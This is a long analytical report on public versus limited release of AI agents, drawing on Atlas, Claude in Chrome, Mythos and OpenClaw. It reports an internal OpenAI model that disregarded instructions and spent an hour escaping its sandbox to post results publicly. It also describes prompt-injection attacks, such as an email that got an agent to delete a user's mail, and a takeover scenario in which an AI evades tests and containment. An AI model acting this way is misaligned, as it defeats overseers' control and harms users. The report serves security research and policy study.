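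In December, OpenAI described its automated red-teaming of Atlas in the same post in which it doubted that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection. The company had trained a language model to attack Atlas's agent. The attacking model writes a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act on reading it. It then revises the instruction and tries again several times, and training rewards it for attacks that work. OpenAI trains the agent to resist the successful attacks and uses them to improve the safeguards around it. This system produced the resignation email. By the time of the post, the company had sent a newly trained version of the agent to all Atlas users.

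This process can fix real problems, but a developer could do most of it before launch. OpenAI said its automated attacker had found strategies that did not appear in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. It said the system was promising because of advantages outsiders lack, including access to the agent's private reasoning and a great deal of computing power. Release adds examples of what real attackers do, which OpenAI said it could feed into the same process. The company gave no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer it made Atlas.

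OpenAI has since shut down Atlas, announcing the closure in July 2026 with an end date of 9 August. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, the company's James Sun said that people were reluctant to change browsers and that building one did not suit OpenAI's strengths, but he did not give prompt injection as a reason.

OpenAI discontinued the Atlas browser but kept its agent's functions. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains that the company moved them into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, building on what it had learned. The replacement can log in to accounts. It can also download files, which the Atlas agent could not do at launch. OpenAI may have learned enough to allow this safely, but it also gave the agent more ways to do damage while the underlying fault remained.

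### Four separate claims

Arguments for release often combine four claims:

- Use reveals faults that nobody knew about.
- Outsiders find more faults than the developer would alone.
- Outsiders supply fixes.
- Exposure prepares society for more powerful systems.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others, and they require different amounts of access.

Ordinary use reveals problems that developers didn't expect. Steinberger told Fridman that many early security reports came from people who had put OpenClaw's control page on the public internet, against his instructions. He was annoyed at first, then accepted that a program which allows this has a fault. A few hundred testers would probably have made the same mistake, but finding rarer faults takes more users. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, a thousand people who each give the agent ten tasks a day would encounter it about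 once every ten days, while a million people would encounter it about 100 times a day. A full release therefore finds rare faults sooner, but it also exposes many more people to them before they are fixed. Developers already know about prompt injection, so the need to discover unknown faults cannot by itself justify releasing a product that is vulnerable to it.

Outsiders can find a product's faults only if the developer lets them attack it, but the public doesn't have to rely on the product for that to happen. Irarrázaval got 2,000 people to attack an agent that guarded nothing of value. A company could run a similar contest on an unreleased product, using invented emails and accounts, and pay for each successful attack. The researchers who tested Atlas and OpenClaw chose them partly because they were popular, so fewer might test an obscure prototype, though prizes could make up some of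 the difference.

Outsiders' ability to fix a product depends mainly on whether they have access to the parts that need fixing, rather than on how many people use it. Steinberger published his code, so anyone can correct it. He was glad of the "free security research" but told Fridman he wished more people would send a pull request (a proposed change to the code) with their complaint. One early critic did, and Steinberger more or less hired him. Atlas users could report attacks, but however many people used the product, only OpenAI could retrain the model.

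Preparing society is the goal that most plausibly requires a full public release, since most people will not adapt to something they have never encountered. Steinberger thought it was good that Moltbook, a site where OpenClaw agents post messages to one another, alarmed people in 2026 rather than in 2030, when AI might be powerful enough to justify the alarm. Published demonstrations can teach some of the same lessons, but few people read security reports. Slower development would also give society more time. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have proposed an international body that could slow the most advanced work so that society and safety research can keep up, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports.

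It is also unclear how well people learn from exposure. Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and said everyone needed to understand responsible use. Willison replied that the average person never really learned to avoid viruses. He thought viruses had been controlled much better on phones, whose makers tightly restrict what software can do.

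## The case for limited release, and the objection about internal use

The case for limited release depends on the claim that a few well-chosen users may teach a developer most of what the whole public would. Its supporters agree with OpenAI that laboratory tests miss problems, but they doubt that finding them takes millions of users. They also accept that some outsiders will encounter a known fault, as long as those people are few and understand what they have agreed to.

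### How a developer limits a release

The simplest method is to cap the number of users. Suppose a fault affects each user in a given month with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n users encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected number of people affected is np. If p is 1 in 200, a pilot with 1,000 users has a better than 99% chance of encountering the fault that month, and about five users would be affected. With a million users, the chance would be only slightly higher, but the fault would affect about 5,000 people.

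Capping the number of users is less useful for rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone in a 1,000-user pilot will encounter it. A small pilot may also reveal little about attackers, who gain less from 1,000 targets than from a million and can save a good attack until the product is popular.

Developers can also choose users for their skill. A thousand security researchers would probably find more prompt injections than a thousand people booking holidays, but they would reveal less about the mistakes ordinary people make. Developers can also limit what the product does, such as by blocking an agent from banking websites.

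Developers learn from a pilot only if they notice what goes wrong, so limited releases usually involve monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default requires customers using its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

Finally, the developer can state in advance what would justify widening access. This makes it harder to widen access just because a rival has launched something. However, companies tend to state vague conditions. Anthropic wanted the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to be "much closer to zero", and OpenAI wanted GPT-6 Astra to have "the right calibration". An outsider could not check whether either company had met its condition.

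### GPT-2 and the argument over its history

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs but often drifted into nonsense after that. The company feared malicious use, so it held back the full model and let a few news outlets try a demonstration version. It then released the model in stages over nine months, starting with less powerful versions. Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

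These stages differed from those of a modern pilot because OpenAI was publishing the model's weights, so it could not recall what people had already downloaded. Steinberger was in the same position with OpenClaw.

In 2025, OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2, a weak system, with "outsized caution" because it believed AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage, who had been closely involved in the discussions about the release, disagreed. Nolan quotes him as saying that none of the caution depended on that belief, and that the launch "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment. Brundage said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked the company.

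The good outcome cannot settle this dispute. OpenAI now considers its fears about misuse overblown, but it did not know that in 2019, so its caution may still have been reasonable. The outcome also does not show that the staging prevented any harm. The disagreement still matters because a company that remembers its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious will probably be less willing to release its next model in stages. Nolan noted that OpenAI's 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment, although the company returned to it the following year with GPT-6 Astra.

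### Anthropic's browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic offered 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan a browser agent, a Chrome extension that could click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports that the company tested the agent beforehand on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking.

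Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate to 11.2%. The company gave the model better instructions for handling sensitive data, blocked some categories of website, including financial services, and began testing classifiers (programs that look for suspicious instructions). It also tested four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions in invisible form fields, and their success rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

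Willison (2025) called the 11.2% attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic measured the rate in an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts with little supervision. By default, users had to approve high-risk actions such as purchases, so the risk to the pilot's users was probably lower.

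Anthropic opened the agent to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December. In November it also reported results from a harder test, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and could adapt its methods. The attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%. Anthropic said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk, and that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

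Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which announced the full release in 2026, gives the latest rates. By then no attacks in the older test succeeded against the newest models, so Anthropic had replaced that test with one using stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Test by Anthropic | Model or product | Success rate without added safeguards | Success rate with safeguards |
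|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Browser pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, adaptive automated attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, attacks from professional red-teamers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with safeguards from November 2025 |
| 2026, attacks from professional red-teamers | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with newer safeguards |

In the 2026 test, Anthropic also recorded that attacks on Claude Fable 5 with the newer safeguards succeeded 0.3% of the time, and said all the successful attacks were low severity.

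With the best safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5's measured rate was 1.4% in one test and 16.7% in the other, about twelve times as high. Much of the difference probably comes from the stronger attacks, although Anthropic had also changed how it ran and graded the tests. The company had therefore widened access based on a figure that was far too low for skilled attackers, because a condition for widening access is easier to meet when the test attacks are weak.

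The fall from 3.8% to zero for Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, because both figures come from the same test. But the test is Anthropic's own, and attackers will develop new methods. Anthropic's separate post, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, says the company's measures "cannot eliminate" the risk.

The pilot clearly limited how many people were exposed to prompt injection while Anthropic improved the agent, but it is hard to tell how much the company learned about these attacks from the first 1,000 users. Anthropic had hoped they would reveal attacks missing from its controlled tests. But in November it credited its progress to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and expert red-teaming, all of which it could have done without a pilot. It later listed real-world monitoring as one of three sources for the attacks it trains on, but did not say how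 many came from that source.

With the full release, Anthropic also let the agent approve its own actions. A classifier checks each action against the user's request and blocks any that do not match. The company gave the agent more users and more independence at the same time, which was a bigger step than the small ones Trager favoured.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the company feared what criminals could do with it. OpenAI had similar concerns about GPT-6 Astra. Both cases are mainly about dangerous capability rather than unreliability, but they show how companies choose users and when they widen access.

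Anthropic announced on 7 April that 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities in important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also gave access to more than 40 others. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, many in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company said general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet.

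The partners found vulnerabilities quickly. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. In October, Anthropic said that the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

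Fixes came much more slowly, at least in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public register by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, the register contained 5,276 valid vulnerabilities, and only 217 were marked as fixed. The register does not fully cover what partners repaired in their own products. Palo Alto Networks, for example, issued five times its usual number of patches in its first monthly round after joining.

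The work of checking reports also fell on people outside the group. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had examined 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it did not have enough people to validate everything its models found. A limited group of users can therefore produce more findings than everyone else can handle, so finding faults faster does not necessarily mean fixing them faster.

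A company that limits a release also has to decide how much the limited group may tell everyone else. Anthropic's agreements with its Glasswing partners initially included confidentiality protections, which the partners had requested. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic later relaxed these terms so that partners could warn other companies, governments and the public.

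On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. The lowest is for defensive work, the second also allows authorised attacks on a customer's systems, and the highest is for a few organisations that test safety systems. The company tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks at the lowest two levels. Its safeguards blocked 46 tasks at the lowest level and none at the second, where the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request.

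Anthropic also offers the public a restricted version of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in areas such as cybersecurity. Most users get nearly all of the model's capabilities, and vetted users get the rest. The public loses less this way than if the whole model were withheld, but the arrangement relies on safeguards that determined users may learn to evade.

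OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it named Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and said it would limit the most advanced features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company's safety work was also meant to stop the model taking unauthorised actions on its own, so reliability was part of the problem. The testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to widen access through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident in the model's behaviour.

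### The gap between developers and the public

A developer that limits public access to a model can still use it internally. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from AI Futures Notes, argues that this can make a delay harmful. While the public waits, the developer can use the new model to build an even more capable one, widening the gap between the systems it has and those that society knows about.

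The author is mainly concerned with an AI taking over on behalf of its own goals or those of a small group of people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company uses a model internally to do AI research.
2. That model helps build a more capable successor and shapes its goals.
3. The company releases the successor, which takes over if it is able and inclined to do so. Otherwise the company uses it internally, and the cycle begins again.
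4. The disaster would happen after a public release, but its cause would lie in the earlier internal use.
5. Safety measures that apply only to public release may therefore come too late.

The author doubts that it would be enough for the company to keep testing the successor and never release it if it is unsafe. A sufficiently capable AI might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it or escape from the company's computers. Rivalry between companies or countries would also create pressure to release such a useful system.

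Delaying public release also means that fewer people can study the model or use it for safety research, concentrates power in the company, and gives society less time to prepare. In a footnote, the author guesses that giving access to a limited number of outside partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of public release. The author therefore recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the best policy would be to release them to the public before using them for that research.

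The author concedes that delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces the danger in the short term. Over roughly one to five years the effect is less clear, because public access also helps defenders and teaches people about the risks. In the long term, the author thinks delay is probably harmful, but the case is not conclusive. The author also concedes that giving defenders a permanent lead might even be the best protection against misuse, though it would be expensive and require discipline.

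The author also concedes, perhaps more damagingly for the argument, that public release lets other companies use a model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs, which could speed up AI development everywhere. The author calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release but guesses that the benefits are greater. The author also accepts that delaying public release could be a useful first step towards delaying internal use. They are "far from confident" that policies which cause such delays do more harm than good, and say they could easily change their mind.

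The argument is weaker for ordinary reliability problems. Withholding an agent that sometimes deletes emails does not leave society unprepared for a takeover, and a developer can tell the public about the fault without releasing the product. But as a safety measure, limited release does have the weakness described in the post, since a company may withhold a product from customers while relying on it more and more for its own work.

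### Faults during internal use

OpenAI had already seen how an unreleased model could affect the outside world. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's chat system, but it followed a public project's instructions to submit results on GitHub instead. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had given up.

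OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the project had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it. The disclosure seems to have been harmless, and perhaps useful, but OpenAI could not undo it. The same thing could have happened with confidential information.

OpenAI paused access to the model after this and other incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

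OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It had found failures that its existing tests had missed, but without releasing the model to the public. The episode is therefore better evidence for limited, monitored use than for public release.

It also supports an Anthropic spokesperson's remark, reported by Mills, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI's model could affect people outside the company even though they could not use it. On 20 September, another unreleased OpenAI model reached a public chatbot while it was being trained, so some faults can cause trouble before a developer starts using a model for its own work.

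These incidents only partly support the AI Futures Notes argument. They show that risks begin before public release, but not that an earlier release would have reduced them. A model that escapes its sandbox in a company test might also escape when deployed to thousands of customers, many of whom would have weaker monitoring.

OpenAI's response to Astra in August came closer to what the post recommended. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Some of the restrictions therefore applied to OpenAI as well as its customers, although the company did not halt all development.

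### What chosen users cannot provide

Vetted users differ from typical users. For its browser pilot, Anthropic wanted people who were comfortable with an agent acting for them and whose computers were not used for sensitive or safety-critical work. It also advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical websites. These precautions were sensible, but they meant the pilot revealed little about how the agent would behave where a mistake could do the most damage, or with people who ignored the advice. A developer could recruit some less experienced users in later stages, with close supervision and compensation for losses, but that would expose the people the early limits were meant to protect.

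Chosen partners also gain an advantage. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which could fix their products before smaller companies had access to the same tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told SC Media that everyone else was "still outside the club", waiting for safeguards that nobody had built.

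Anthropic says independent researchers and maintainers of open-source software can now apply for the lowest level of access. But its safeguards blocked 46 of the 50 test tasks at that level, while existing Glasswing members moved to the highest level.

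## OpenClaw: what public fixing achieved and what it left unsolved

Anthropic chose the first 1,000 users of its browser agent, whereas anyone could install OpenClaw, read its code and look for faults in it. This makes OpenClaw the closest thing yet to a test of the open approach. In the post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's team accept that nothing that can run tools and hold credentials is safe by default, but they write that "being open is why we got safer quickly". The public record supports that claim for ordinary bugs, but much less for prompt injection.

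### The first year

Steinberger released the agent on 24 November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It attracted little attention until late January 2026, when he renamed it OpenClaw. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, counted 60,000 new GitHub stars in the next four days. By 3 March OpenClaw had more stars than any other software project on the site. By late April it had 1,800 contributors and over 360,000 stars, though stars don't measure how many people ran the agent.

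In February, OpenClaw had no dedicated security team and paid no rewards for reporting faults, according to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026). Anyone could also add a skill to ClawHub, the project's public library, without a code review. Koi Security, a security company, examined 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. The total later reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. ClawHub's malicious-skill detector is only a partial remedy, since engineers at the security company Trail of Bits bypassed both it and several other companies' scanners.

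Some users put themselves at risk through their settings. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found tens of thousands of agent installations exposed on the internet. OpenClaw's gateway, the central process that passes messages between its parts, accepts connections only from the user's own machine by default, according to an advisory in GitLab's database. So many owners of exposed copies had probably changed a setting.

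Outside help arrived within weeks. In mid-February, Fort reported in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that his company had used an AI system to discover, disclose and fix 15 vulnerabilities, by its count about a fifth of the 73 disclosed by then. The project was becoming a foundation, which Steinberger hoped would keep it independent of any one company. In April the foundation was still waiting for its banking arrangements, and he said it would need full-time staff. Meanwhile, companies lent engineers to review reports and strengthen the code, and he particularly credited those from NVIDIA.

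By late August the developers had released OpenClaw 2.0 and simplified the installation that Steinberger had deliberately kept difficult. The new version included a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and it stored passwords and keys unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

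In September the project reported the results of an audit by Trail of Bits. The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, and the developers fixed all those they could act on (ClawBeat, *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit*, 2026). Five days after that report, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity fault, a missing permission check in OpenClaw's connection to Slack.

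### Why the counts differ

In *State of the Claw*, an April 2026 talk, Steinberger said the project had received 1,142 security advisories, about 16.6 a day, and that 99 were rated critical. The project had published about 469 and closed 60%. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April. Zhang and colleagues found 602 published by 15 May.

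These figures are compatible. At 16.6 a day, 1,142 reports would take about 69 days to arrive, roughly the time from the end of January to 10 April. Outside researchers can normally see only published advisories, so the 470 in the academic study are almost certainly the ones Steinberger counted as published, give or take one. The figure of 602 covers another month. Other trackers have smaller totals because they use different rules for what to include, and the public trackers cited by Li and colleagues listed just over 100 advisories by April.

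A report is only a claim that something is wrong. Maintainers publish an advisory when they accept the claim and want to warn users. A fix is a change to the code. One report can lead to several changes, though many lead to none.

Steinberger's figure for closed reports is harder to interpret. If "closed" covers every report the maintainers had finished with, published or not, they had closed about 216 without publishing them and still had about 457 to deal with. If it covers only reports they rejected, the 60% closed and 41% published account for all the reports, allowing for rounding, and there was almost no backlog. For critical reports, OpenClaw's blog post counts published and rejected reports separately, with 14 published and 95 closed as invalid.

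Zhang and colleagues wanted the code from before and after each repair, so they looked for the commit, or recorded change, that fixed each fault. They searched OSV.dev, a public database that links some advisories to commits, but could not find the fix for 130 of the 602 advisories (22%). They dropped these and another 26 whose affected files contained no code their tools could scan, which left 446.

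A fault with no commit in the records may still have been fixed. Developers sometimes repair a fault in several steps. One of OpenClaw's repairs to its Telegram connection took two commits and a further change to convert users' old settings. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) observes that many entries in the US National Vulnerability Database point to several patches for one vulnerability, and *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) proposes a way to reconstruct such repairs. Developers also fix some faults without labelling the change as a security repair. To find out whether the 130 faults remain, someone would have to test a current version for each of them. Faults with a recorded commit may also remain, because a commit does not prove that the repair worked.

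### What kind of fault people repaired

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by the part of OpenClaw where the fault lay.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Link between the model's decisions and the tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
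| Skills and plug-ins | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window (the text the model processes) | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of these are faults that programmers know how to repair. For example, 13 of the early advisories concerned lists of people allowed to give the agent orders. The lists accepted display names or usernames, which people can change, when they should have accepted only permanent account numbers. Developers had made the same mistake separately in the connections to several chat apps, and one of the project's own tests treated it as correct behaviour. They fixed the Telegram and Nextcloud Talk connections mostly by deleting the code that accepted names, so nobody could pass as someone on the list by changing their name.

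Other repairs took more work. OpenClaw had relied on the default settings of Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, to secure its sandbox. The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six.

Prompt injection enters through the context window, and the repairs there were less complete. In four cases, text from outside sources, such as the description of a Slack channel, reached the model without enough protection. In a fifth case, a message from one agent session to another looked like an instruction from the user. The developers fixed this by recording where each message came from and adding a short label for the model. The record is reliable, and ordinary software can act on it, but the model may still follow a labelled message that it should ignore.

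The audit offers some evidence that the ordinary faults became less serious. Two of its 24 faults (8%) were rated high severity, compared with 134 of the 446 advisories (30%) that Zhang and colleagues analysed. This comparison assumes that the two sets of ratings used similar standards. The audit found no critical faults, but this is weaker evidence of improvement because only 12 of the 446 advisories were critical. A random selection of 24 advisories would contain no critical ones about half the time.

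But similar faults kept appearing. The auditors found permissions that failed to carry through a series of requests, and checks that examined one resource before the agent acted on another. Suwansathit and colleagues trace such problems to OpenClaw's design, which makes trust decisions separately in each part. They argue that patching one part at a time cannot reliably stop attacks that combine weaknesses in several of them. Outsiders helped repair hundreds of individual bugs, but the design that produced many of them was slower to change.

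### Whether prompt injection remained unsolved

The public may have fixed ordinary bugs and left the open problem alone, as the table seems to show, but the 2.3% figure is poor evidence for this.

OpenClaw's maintainers reject reports that show only a prompt injection, so most prompt injections are never counted, however many people find them. The companies that train the models also do much of the work on the problem, and that work would never appear in an OpenClaw advisory. Some repairs in the other rows also help with prompt injection, since a stronger sandbox limits what an agent can do after it follows a malicious instruction.

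*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reports a much larger share. In its classification of weaknesses that people had described on Reddit and GitHub, 16.7% fell under injection. This category also includes ordinary failures to check input, so the share for prompt injection alone is lower.

People who worked on the problem provide better evidence. In April, Steinberger said stronger models had become better at handling a single web page or email that OpenClaw had marked as untrusted, but that someone who could interact with an agent repeatedly and without restriction might still succeed in attacking it. He thought developers could explore using several models as a defence, or giving people more privileges as they earned trust, but he did not present either as a finished solution.

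Suwansathit and colleagues reached a similar view by examining the code. A command rule checks only the command itself, which may look legitimate even if the model chose it because of a malicious email. They propose labelling every piece of text in the context window with its origin and letting the agent use certain tools only if the instruction came from a trusted source. Their proposal extends the repair for messages between sessions. The idea is useful and came from outsiders who could read the code, but they did not build or test it.

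The problem remained open, although models became more resistant. How much OpenClaw's users contributed to that progress is unclear. They supplied many examples of attacks, but training on more examples does not necessarily make an agent safer. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. In three of four tests, agents retrained on a larger collection of prompt injections became easier to hijack. According to the item's headline, automated red-teaming may find the same attack thousands of times. If OpenClaw's public attackers also repeated one another, model developers might have learned more from a few varied attacks by experts.

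### The cost of reading the reports

Public participation created a lot of work for the maintainers. At half an hour per report, reviewing 16.6 reports a day would take one maintainer more than eight hours every day, including weekends, before any repairs. Steinberger said many reports appeared to come from AI agents, but the maintainers still had to read them carefully because they could not trust an automated system to judge every case. Reports rarely included useful fixes, and a rushed repair could break the product. Steinberger said volunteers alone struggled to keep up.

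OpenClaw closed 95 critical reports as invalid, 87% of all the critical reports it received. Some merely described the agent running commands, which is its purpose. In response, the developers published a document describing what OpenClaw is supposed to do and whom it trusts, so that maintainers could close such reports more quickly. This is the project's own account, and an outside reviewer might have accepted some of the reports it rejected. Steinberger, for example, dismissed one report rated at maximum severity partly because he believed hardly anyone used the configuration it concerned.

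The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why automated reports cause so much work. They used 229 early advisories to write rules for finding faults in agents, then added the rules to two standard code scanners. The scanners flagged files involved in 66.8% and 75.1% of 217 later advisories, up from 21.7% and 13.8% without the rules. But on a current version of OpenClaw, the scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. The researchers checked 25 findings from each scanner, and only three in each sample matched the fault the rule described. At ten minutes per finding, checking the smaller set would take almost 580 hours.

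Trail of Bits and OpenAI tried to reduce this burden with Patch the Planet, the programme that included the OpenClaw audit. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that security engineers review findings before maintainers see them, then help write patches and tests. In its first week the programme produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The programme was closer to what Steinberger had asked for, but it depended on professional engineers with time set aside for the work.

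### What users and developers did about the risk

For a study published in October 2026, Akhond and colleagues collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts, dated January to July, from 13 forums related to OpenClaw and used two AI models to find those about security. Both models flagged 1,218 posts, and the researchers read these and kept 162. They also examined 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related and kept 180 that described a definite concern. Two people assessed each item independently, and a third settled disagreements.

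Access problems, such as weak logins and agents with more permissions than they needed, made up the largest share of the 521 identified weaknesses, at 35.3%. Accidental exposure of private information came next, at 18.4%. These are shares of reported weaknesses, so they do not show how often each problem occurs among all users.

In the comments, the researchers found 543 suggestions for reducing risk, such as giving the agent a GitHub account key that only lets it propose changes. Limiting the agent's access was the most common suggestion (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%), monitoring its actions (14%) and being careful about skills (12%). Protecting passwords and keys, requiring human approval and restricting network access each made up 10%.

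Most of this is advice, and the study did not measure how many people followed it. A few users described their own habits, such as making the agent ask for confirmation before every change. Developers built some of the same protections into the product. After one GitHub issue, they improved the record of an agent's actions, because poor records had made prompt injections hard to detect. After another, they added a screen that shows pending actions for the user to approve. Of the 180 issues, 137 were closed when the researchers collected them, though some may have been closed without a fix.

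Akhond and colleagues infer that users were often making up for missing safeguards, and recommend turning protections on by default. OpenClaw 2.0 left its new sandbox off by default, even though isolation was the second most common piece of advice. Experienced users can turn the sandbox on, but a newcomer who chose OpenClaw for its simpler installation may not know that it exists.

### Losses, and defences that spread

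Documented losses are fewer and less certain than the vulnerability counts might suggest. On Reddit, one person complained that the agent had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another described an agent that repeated a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. A third claimed that developers had installed something that secretly took their passwords and keys. Akhond and colleagues did not verify these reports. The deletion of Summer Yue's emails is better documented.

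None of the academic studies counts victims or adds up the money lost. The 1,184 malicious skills show that criminals made a serious effort, but any one skill might have had no victims or thousands. Likewise, an installation could be exposed without anyone being harmed. The losses could still be large, because people may not notice a stolen password or may never connect the theft with their agent.

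Defences first built for OpenClaw are also hard to find in unrelated products. Adversa AI published SecureClaw, a free security tool for OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues expect many of their scanning rules to work on other agents, but have tested them only on OpenClaw. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 products derived from OpenClaw and found that their makers had mainly changed security, how the agent carries out tasks, and where it runs. These developers could build on OpenClaw because its code was public, but their changes do not show that its defences work elsewhere. Knowledge may have spread in ways that are harder to trace, for example if other developers read about OpenClaw's faults and avoided them.

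### A comparison that could settle the matter

Researchers could make part of the necessary comparison now, because OpenClaw's old code is still public. They could run the January 2026 version and the latest version, each with an older and a newer model, and attack all four combinations in the same ways. Comparing the two versions with the same model would show what the repairs to OpenClaw achieved, while comparing the two models with the same version would show how much of the improvement came from the companies that trained them. They would also have to check that each combination could still do useful work, since an agent that refuses everything would pass any security test.

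*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) offers a possible starting point for measuring progress. In its test of QClaw, one of the variants, 113 of 205 attacks (55.1%) succeeded. A single figure cannot show progress, but researchers could repeat the attacks on older and newer versions and add attackers who adapt to the defences.

This experiment would show how much safer OpenClaw became, but not whether a public release was necessary. To test that, researchers would need a similar agent whose developer kept it in limited release and spent a comparable amount on expert testing. They could then compare how long each project took to repair a fault, how often similar faults returned and how many people were harmed in the meantime.

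Published advisories would be a poor basis for the comparison, because a product whose developers fix faults without properly disclosing them will have fewer advisories than an equally faulty one whose developers publish everything. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that outside researchers found a serious fault in Anthropic's coding tool and then a way around the first fix, and that Anthropic then released a fuller one. A different researcher accused the company of fixing two other faults without properly informing users.

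The Trail of Bits audit suggests that a limited release could have achieved a good deal. Trail of Bits engineers reported their findings to OpenClaw privately, and they could do the same for a product that nobody else had used. But OpenClaw's developers say that some of the companies helping to secure it also run it in their own businesses. An unreleased agent would have no business users to help, so its developer would probably have to pay for more of the work.
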